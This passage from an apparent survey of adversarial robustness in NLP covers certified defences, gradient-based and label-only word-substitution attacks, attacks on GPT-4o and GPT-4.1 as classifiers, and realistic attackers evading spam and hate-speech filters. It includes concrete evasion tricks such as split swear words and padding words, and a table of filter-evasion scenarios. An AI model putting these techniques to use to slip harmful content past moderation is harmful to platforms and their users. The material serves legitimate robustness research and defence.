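Such slack grows from layer to layer, so Jia and colleagues trained their networks to keep the limits tight by minimising a weighted sum of the ordinary error and the upper limit on the worst-case error. The table shows the results for a convolutional network on IMDB. The network's true accuracy against the best possible attack lies between the values in the two columns.

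| Training | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under the genetic attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| Random substitutions added to the data | 0.3% | 35.2% |
| Interval bounds | 74.2% | 75.0% |

With interval training, the two figures differ by less than one point, so a better search could gain no more than that. Interval training also lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) applied the same technique to misspellings as well as synonyms.

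The method doesn't work on BERT. When *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) tried it, the intervals grew exponentially with the number of layers and became too wide to prove robustness.

### Certificates from random rewording

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) certifies BERT's robustness using only the model's outputs. Its method, a form of randomized smoothing, classifies many random rewordings of a text and returns the most frequent answer. This resembles the vote over eight copies, but it comes with a proof that covers attackers who know about the vote.

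Let g(X, c) be the probability that a random rewording of the text X gets class c. Each word has a set of random replacements, and synonyms have overlapping sets. If "good" and "great" share 95% of their random replacements, an attacker who swaps one for the other has little influence on which rewordings come out. For each word x, let qₓ be the smallest overlap between its set and that of any permitted synonym. If the attacker may change every word, the altered text X′ satisfies

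|g(X′, c) − g(X, c)| ≤ q_X, where q_X = 1 − (the product of all qₓ)

The attacker can lower the correct class's share of the vote by at most q_X and raise the runner-up's by up to the same amount, so the answer is certified if the correct class leads by more than 2q_X. With three replaceable words and overlaps of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.90, their product is 0.81 and q_X is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, so the lead must exceed 0.38. A vote of 80% to 20%, a lead of 0.60, is certified, but the 0.30 lead in a 65% to 35% vote is too small. The program estimates the vote shares from a sample, so the certificate holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99%.

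In a long review with dozens of replaceable words, the overlaps have to be almost perfect. Ye and colleagues achieved this by following chains of synonyms from each word and keeping the nearest words they reached, up to 100. If a chain has no more than 100 words, all its members share the same set, so swapping them does not affect the vote.

Larger sets make the vote more stable but distort the text more. With a convolutional network on IMDB, sets of up to 20 words gave 88.5% accuracy on unaltered reviews and 65.6% certified accuracy. Sets of up to 100 gave 88.1% and 81.2%, and sets of up to 1,000 gave 67.5% and 65.1%.

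Certified accuracy on IMDB reached 87.35% with BERT, which Ye and colleagues contrast with the 20.1% accuracy that an ordinary BERT kept under TextFooler. This comparison is probably too favourable, because their synonyms need a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, while TextFooler's threshold is 0.5. An unrestricted TextFooler could therefore use many words that the certificate doesn't cover. Ye and colleagues leave attacks with words outside the list to future work.

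### Certificates and the substitution list

If the permitted substitutes for "good" are "great" and "fine", a certificate for "a good film" doesn't cover "a decent film" or a text with an inserted word. A word may also have few or no permitted substitutes. In the vocabulary of 50,000 words that Jia and colleagues examined, 24,389 had none, so the proof doesn't cover any replacement of those words.

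A list that allows too many substitutes does more harm. If "bad" is on the list for "good", a certificate for "a good film" requires the classifier to give the same answer for "a bad film". A classifier that meets this requirement is wrong about one of them, but this would count as a success in certified accuracy.

Chains of near-synonyms make this a practical problem. Jia and colleagues considered making the classifier automatically robust by having it treat all neighbouring words as one word, but this would have put 19,122 words in a single group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Interval bounds avoid this because each word's box contains only its own neighbours. Random rewording along chains carries a similar risk, which the limit of 100 words reduces. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* criticises SAFER for connecting unrelated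 words in this way, and reports that SAFER gained some robustness only by lowering clean accuracy from 96% to 82%.

The substitution lists in these experiments are better than the worst case. Jia and colleagues took theirs from the 2018 genetic attack, but always chose substitutes for the original sentence, so the text can't drift. Human readers found that this attack often changes a text's meaning, but it probably seldom changes the sentiment, since a faster version of it seldom did. It is therefore mostly fair to require a model to give the same answer for a film review after substitutions. This is less clear for entailment, where a change like "kid" to "girl" alters the correct answer, so the certified accuracy of 72.7% on SNLI may include some certificates for wrong answers.

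Training a classifier to ignore synonym swaps can also make it ignore changes that alter the meaning. Chen and colleagues found that on two datasets of sentence pairs, models became more vulnerable to antonym swaps as they became more robust to synonym swaps. They also trained models with SAFER and tested them on added or removed negations, such as changing "I can do it" to "I can't do it". In detecting duplicate questions, the models missed more of these changes as their robustness to synonyms rose. They found no significant effect on MNLI.

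### Counting changed words instead

Some later certificates limit the number of edits as well as, or instead of, the choice of words. *Text-CRS* (2023) extends smoothing to four kinds of word-level edit. *CERT-ED* (2024) certifies a text against changes within a limited edit distance by deleting tokens at random before the vote. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) and *S-GBT* (2026) still address substitutions. The former trains models to be less sensitive to changes in their input.

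*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applied smoothing to ChatGPT-3.5 using only queries. The method makes copies of a text with random words replaced by near-synonyms, keeps the largest cluster of similar copies, and takes a vote among the model's answers to them. The reported certified radius, the number of words that can change without changing the answer, averaged 3.51 words on AG News and 1.58 on SST-2 film reviews.

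These guarantees are weaker than they look, for two reasons. First, a language model shortens each text to its most informative words, and the radius applies to the shortened version. An attacker edits the full text, which may change which words are kept. Second, the proof assumes that the words filled in at random don't depend on the words they replace. But the filled-in words are synonyms, so they do depend on the original words, which the attacker may have changed.

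A radius also doesn't restrict which replacement words are used. On AG News, requiring the label to stay the same is reasonable, because three arbitrary word changes seldom turn a sports report into business news. On SST-2, however, a radius of one requires the label to stay the same even when "good" is replaced with "bad".

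## Real attackers, limited access and large language models

The usual attacker in these experiments sees the classifier's probabilities, queries it hundreds of times about one text, and has to preserve that text's meaning and fluency. Few people outside a laboratory fit this description. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, consider someone who wants to get an offensive message past a website's filter. This person learns only whether the filter accepted the message, probably knows nothing about language models, and won't submit a thousand versions. Readers may notice the edits, as long as they understand the message. *From Hero to Zéroe* (2020) had already called synonym attacks implausible for spammers, who would need to know the model or have unrestricted access to its predictions.

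Defenders still have reasons to assume a stronger attacker. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) assumes attackers know the details of the detector, because the code is often public and attackers can find out the rest. It also cites Kerckhoffs's principle, the cryptographic rule that a system should stay secure even if everything about it is public.

This argument supports only half of the standard threat model. Assuming access to probabilities is cautious because it makes the attacker stronger than most real ones. But the similarity constraint makes the attacker weaker, so a classifier that withstands TextFooler may still fail against someone who misspells words freely.

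### Attacks with full access

Gradients can't produce a replacement word directly, but an attacker who knows the model's parameters can use them to rank the words that exist. *HotFlip* used this idea against a classifier that reads single characters, and *OutFlip* (2021) gives a version for words. Let x(i, w) be 1 if the word w stands at position i and 0 otherwise, and let L be the classifier's error. The estimated rise in L from replacing word a with word b at position i is

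∂L/∂x(i, b) − ∂L/∂x(i, a)

Suppose the derivatives at the last position of "The plot is thin but charming" are −0.4 for "charming", −0.1 for "pleasant" and 0.5 for "quaint" (invented numbers). Subtracting the derivative for "charming" gives an estimated rise of 0.3 for "pleasant" and 0.9 for "quaint". The attack chooses the swap with the highest estimate, considering only words that are similar enough to the original and have the same part of speech.

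One gradient computation estimates how much every possible single-word swap would change the model's error. For a 20-word text and a vocabulary of 30,000, that covers 600,000 swaps, whereas TextFooler needs a query for each replacement it tests. But the estimate is a linear approximation around the original text, and other words are far away in embedding space, so the actual change in error can be quite different.

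*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* avoids choosing a single swap at the start. Its attack gives each position a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and feeds the model blends, such as 70% "charming" and 30% "quaint". Blends can change smoothly, so the attack can improve the probabilities by following the gradient. It draws the blends at random with a method called Gumbel-softmax, whose temperature setting controls how close each blend is to a single token. The attack minimises

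L(Θ) = E[ℓ] + λ_lm × NLL + λ_sim × ρ

Here Θ is the table of scores that determines the probabilities, and E[ℓ] is the average adversarial loss, which is low when the model gives a wrong answer. NLL measures how improbable the text is under a language model, and ρ penalises low similarity, measured with BERTScore. The weights λ_lm and λ_sim set how much fluency and similarity count. Both are soft constraints, with no threshold that excludes a text, so the attack can produce a less similar text if that makes the model's error more certain.

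Once the attack has good probabilities, it can draw many altered texts from them. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that these texts can also be used to attack other models. Someone with full access to one model can therefore use it to prepare an attack on another model that doesn't give full access.

### Attacks that see only the label

With hard-label access, an attacker can't tell whether a replacement brought the text closer to a wrong answer. Many methods therefore start with a heavily altered text that the model already gets wrong, and move back towards the original. Suppose the classifier labels "The plot is thin but charming" positive and the altered version, "The scheme is slim but quaint", negative. The attack restores "plot" and then "thin", and keeps both changes because the label stays negative. Restoring "charming" turns the label positive, so the attack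 undoes that step and ends with "The plot is thin but quaint". This takes four queries, but a 200-word review needs many more.

Liang and colleagues object that this approach wastes queries and tends to produce poor text. Their PivotAttack starts from the original text and looks for a small set of words that, when kept, usually preserve the predicted label even if other words are changed at random. In the phrase "shaping one great character interaction throughline", keeping only "great" was not enough, but keeping both "great" and "character" preserved the label in more than the required 85% of cases. To save queries, PivotAttack treats the choice of set as a multi-armed bandit problem, like a gambler working out which of several slot machines pays best, and directs its queries to the sets that are hardest to tell apart. It then replaces the words in the chosen set.

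With 100 queries per text, PivotAttack fooled BERT on 47.5% of MR sentences, 30.6% of SST-2 sentences, 15.5% of Amazon reviews and 9.7% of Yelp reviews. It changed about 6% of the words in the sentences and 1% to 2% in the reviews. PivotAttack's lead over other methods is usually small. HyGloadAttack, which starts from a heavily altered text, did equally well on Yelp and slightly better on Amazon, at 16.3%.

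Searching for the right words accounts for only part of this success. When Liang and colleagues chose the set of words at random in attacks on an LSTM, the success rate fell from 50.6% to 46.0% on MR and from 16.8% to 13.7% on Yelp.

Like TextFooler, PivotAttack tends to pick the words that carry the meaning. In a review that begins "it's hard to resist his enthusiasm", it picked "hard" and "resist". Liang and colleagues write that changing these words destroys the positive sentiment, and they present this as evidence that the method finds meaningful words. But if the positive sentiment is gone, the classifier is right to change its answer.

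### Do attackers need to hide their edits?

Zhang and colleagues took the traditional view in 2019 that a practical attack must be unnoticeable and grammatical, since grammar-checking software can easily find invalid words. Chen and colleagues disagree, arguing that a real attacker cares most about fooling the detector, getting the harmful message across and using few queries, and less about small edits and good grammar. Their example is an absurd, obscene message that ends "because the toaster had tits". The PWWS attack changes this to "because the wassailer have breast", which loses the point. When Chen and colleagues imitate a real attacker, they put a space inside a swear word earlier in the message and add "peace peace peace" at the end, and any reader can still understand it.

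They also cite security research from 2019 that found people spreading illicit online advertising used only simple tricks. Their own attack, ROCKET, combines misspellings with added harmless words and uses only the classifier's decisions. They took its rules from real users' posts, practitioners' experience, research papers, competition reports and their own intuition, so ROCKET only approximates what real attackers do.

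Chen and colleagues tested ROCKET on Advbench, their collection of ten datasets for tasks such as detecting spam and hate speech. The table gives success rates for five of the datasets, with the average number of queries in brackets.

| Dataset | What the classifier detects | Accuracy before | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | ROCKET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUN | Unreliable news | 99.2% | 0.4% (1,294) | 7.0% (3,967) | 7.2% (300) |
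| Amazon-LB | Unverified product reviews | 92.1% | 9.0% (740) | 43.0% (1,625) | 38.7% (219) |
| HSOL | Hateful or offensive tweets | 95.7% | 10.4% (78) | 56.8% (139) | 72.4% (19) |
| SpamAssassin | Spam emails | 99.3% | 0.2% (962) | 2.2% (4,336) | 1.1% (60) |
| EDENCE | Sensitive information in emails | 96.3% | 23.9% (95) | 90.3% (141) | 84.5% (21) |

ROCKET's main advantage is that it needs few queries. BERT-Attack succeeds about as often or more often on four of the five datasets, but it needs class probabilities and about seven to seventy times as many queries. On the tweets, an older misspelling attack called DeepWordBug succeeded most often, at 85.4%.

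None of the attacks Chen and colleagues tried succeeded on more than 2.2% of the SpamAssassin emails. TextFooler's success rates are far below the 80% to 95% it reached against BERT on the standard datasets. Spam probably differs from ordinary email in so many words that replacing a few has little effect, though the experiments also differ in other ways. Success on film reviews is therefore a poor guide to how easily a spammer could get past a filter.

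Dyrmishi and colleagues argue the other side, though not as a direct reply. Spam, phishing and false news must still persuade people after passing the filter. An attack fails if it leaves hate speech no longer sounding hateful, or a phishing email so awkwardly worded that the recipient suspects a machine wrote it. The researchers cite an altered news story that fooled a detector but mentioned a "Donald Hobo", which few readers would believe. They also reject character-level attacks for this purpose because readers easily notice them.

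The two groups disagree less than this suggests. Both require the altered text to keep its message, and Chen and colleagues concede that spam and false news work better if they read naturally. Dyrmishi and colleagues write that the right criteria depend on the threat model, and that human judgement matters less when no people are involved. Their survey may overstate how suspicious ordinary readers would be, since participants knew that a computer had altered some of the texts. Readers are also unlikely to be surprised by misspelled insults in a comment section.

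The necessary constraints depend on what the text has to achieve once it is past the classifier:

| Scenario | What the altered text must do | What the attacker can give up |
|---|---|---|
| Posting an insult past a comment filter | Readers understand the insult | Grammar, fluency and hidden edits |
| Sending spam | The offer and the contact details survive, and fluent text helps | The original wording |
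| Phishing or spreading false news | The false claim survives and people believe it | Closeness to any original text |
| Posting a fake review | It sounds like a customer and keeps its sentiment | Closeness to any original text |
| Sending secrets to an accomplice past an email filter | The accomplice can recover the information | Readability for everyone else |
| Testing one's own classifier | Readers give the original label to a text that users might write | Limits on access and queries |

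None of the five malicious attackers needs a high cosine similarity to an original text. The standard threat model best fits the developer in the last row.

Newer work on security tasks still uses the older measures. *Q-FAKER* (2025) uses eight classifiers from Chen and colleagues' benchmark to test an attack that needs no queries to the target model. It reports the altered texts' USE similarity, perplexity and number of new grammatical errors. These measures suit phishing better than insults, and none of them measures whether the text still conveys its harmful message. Singh and colleagues give the harm that manipulated reviews could do to investors as one reason for their 2026 attack, but the attack needs the model's scores for every version of a text it tries.

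### Tests on commercial services

TextBugger, from 2018, is the best-known attempt to attack systems in real use. According to Dyrmishi and colleagues, its targets included Google's Perspective, which scores comments for toxicity, and Facebook's fastText, a text classification tool. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* explains that TextBugger chooses between misspelling a word and replacing it with a synonym. Its success therefore can't show how well synonyms alone would have worked. Results from 2018 are also weak evidence about the same companies' systems today.

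More recently, *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) used synonym substitution to attack the commercial translation services of Google, Alibaba and Baidu. It measured the relative drop in BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches a reference translation. For English to French, with five attempts per sentence, the drop was 27% for Google, 49% for Alibaba and 46% for Baidu. For English to Chinese, it was between 47% and 64%.

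The average similarity between original and altered sentences was 0.86 to 0.88, lower than in the same attack on classifiers. BLEU also penalises correct translations here. If an attack replaces "big" with "large", a good translator may choose a different French word, which no longer matches the reference. The drop in BLEU therefore reflects both translation errors and faithful translations of altered sentences.

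### Large language models as classifiers

A large language model can classify text without fine-tuning when prompted to choose from a list of labels. Liang and colleagues tested two small models this way, Gemma 3 (1 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion). They also tested a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5. Each cell shows the model's accuracy on the original texts, followed by PivotAttack's success rate with 100 queries. The Yahoo dataset contains questions on ten topics.

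| Target model | Yelp | MR | Yahoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 96.5% / 9.7% | 85.0% / 47.5% | 79.1% / 39.7% |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | 98.3% / 3.9% | 97.0% / 32.1% | 64.0% / 46.2% |
| Qwen2.5, prompt only | 89.0% / 16.1% | 79.7% / 44.1% | 23.7% / 93.5% |
| Gemma 3, prompt only | 81.7% / 39.8% | 71.5% / 62.2% | 19.6% / 88.7% |

Qwen2.5 classified fewer than a quarter of the original Yahoo questions correctly, and random guessing would get 10%, so the 93.5% on that dataset is less alarming than it looks. Predictions this uncertain are easy to change. Within each dataset, the more accurate models are mostly harder to fool, whether or not they are large language models. Jin and colleagues concluded the same about older networks.

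*Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* attacked much larger models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. A language model may answer with a label that isn't on the list, such as "happy" instead of "joy", which complicates attacks designed for a fixed set of labels. The method, TDOA, gets round this by building a substitute model with a few broad classes:

1. It collects the target model's labels for 50 texts.
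2. It turns each text and its labels into a vector, and sorts the vectors into three clusters.
3. It trains its own classifier to predict the cluster.
4. It attacks this classifier with synonyms, pushing each text towards the cluster farthest from it in meaning.
5. It submits the best result, or the best five, to the real target.

The table compares TDOA with two other attacks that can access only the model's predicted label. The Emotion dataset consists of Twitter messages, each labelled with one of six emotions, and SST5 grades film reviews from "very negative" to "very positive". CE Attack prompts the model to state its confidence and uses the stated confidence to guide the search.

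| Attack | Queries per text | Emotion: GPT-4o | Emotion: GPT-4.1 | SST5: GPT-4o | SST5: GPT-4.1 | Mean similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LimeAttack | 25 to 26 | 23.1% | 24.9% | 31.1% | 30.5% | 0.98 to 0.99 |
| CE Attack | 12 to 17 | 58.0% | 60.3% | 55.6% | 66.8% | 0.93 to 0.94 |
| TDOA, one attempt | 1 | 40.8% | 50.3% | 32.0% | 50.8% | 0.97 |
| TDOA, five attempts | 5 | 63.7% | 75.2% | 56.1% | 80.7% | 0.97 |

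The query counts don't include the 50 texts that the target model has to label first. Those extra queries matter little in an attack on thousands of texts, but they matter to an attacker with a single message.

The success rates are harder to interpret because any change of label counts as a success, including a change from "positive" to "very positive" or from "joy" to "love". Readers might disagree about such labels even without an attack, and a slightly stronger synonym can justify a different grade. An attack also succeeds by this rule if the model answers "joy" for the original text and "happy" for the altered text, although both answers describe the same emotion. It would help to know how often the models give different answers when run twice on the same text.

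TDOA's similarity limit is also weaker than a normal threshold. The attack replaces words until its own classifier's prediction changes or the similarity falls to 0.94 or below. As the formula is written, it returns the text that crossed the limit rather than the last one above it. Sorting the texts into four clusters instead of two raised the average success rate from 38% to 50% but lowered similarity from 0.976 to 0.947.

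The same study tested classifiers that can give a text several labels, and measured the share of the original labels that disappeared. If a model's output changes from "joy", "surprise" and "love" to only "joy", the attack scores two thirds. With one attempt, TDOA removed 29% to 53% of the labels given by three smaller models related to BERT.

Asking GPT-4o to rephrase each text before classification gave some protection. On Emotion, it lowered the success rate of a single attack attempt from 40.8% to 21.4% against GPT-4o and from 50.3% to 36.0% against GPT-4.1. On SST5, it lowered the rate by about six percentage points for each model.

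These results seem to contradict those of Sultana and colleagues, who found that small edits and paraphrases almost never fooled GPT-4o. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Sultana's team asked GPT-4o to recognise content such as spam and hate speech, where the classes are far apart, and swapping a synonym rarely makes an advertisement read like a private message. The methods also differ, since TDOA and CE Attack target the words that matter most to a classifier.

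Sultana's team had much more success when language models rewrote the whole text and used the target's answers to improve the next attempt. Against GPT-4o, this worked in a quarter to nearly all cases, depending on the task. The language model used as the similarity filter wasn't always reliable. When Llama 3 was the judge, it gave high similarity scores to many texts that contained only fragments of the original, so some of the successful attacks on spam detection may have worked by deleting the spam.

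GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 predate the current generation of models, so these rates may not hold for newer ones. Newer models aren't necessarily more robust, since TDOA and CE Attack both succeeded more often against GPT-4.1 than against the older GPT-4o.

### Bangla

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from English, where attackers have good dictionaries, word vectors and sentence encoders. In *destroR*, Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025) studied Bangla, which has more than 230 million speakers but few such resources. They fine-tuned five language models to classify texts as positive, negative or neutral, trained them further on altered texts, and then attacked them.

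Averaged over the models and four datasets, BAE still succeeded in 54.2% of cases and TextFooler in 32.1%. Translating a text into English and back succeeded in 21.5%, and paraphrasing in 15.3%. Training on several kinds of altered text at once lowered BAE's success rate only slightly, to 51.7%. MuRIL, a model for Indian languages, was the hardest to fool, with a BAE success rate of 40.2%. Two models made specifically for Bangla were easier to fool, at 58.6% and 64.2%. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that MuRIL's broader vocabulary makes it less dependent on single tokens, but haven't tested this.

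BAE outperformed TextFooler on Bangla, whereas Garg and Ramakrishnan found the opposite on most English datasets when both attacks only replaced words. TextFooler may do worse in Bangla because synonym resources are scarce, while BAE needs only a masked language model. But BAE was also one of the two attacks that most often changed the sentiment readers perceived in the English survey, and its Bangla successes may include many such cases. Ahmed and colleagues filtered their own attacks with a multilingual sentence encoder, which they say can overrate similarity in very short Bangla texts. They acknowledge that human readers still need to check the results, and one of the successful paraphrases they print changes the meaning of the original.
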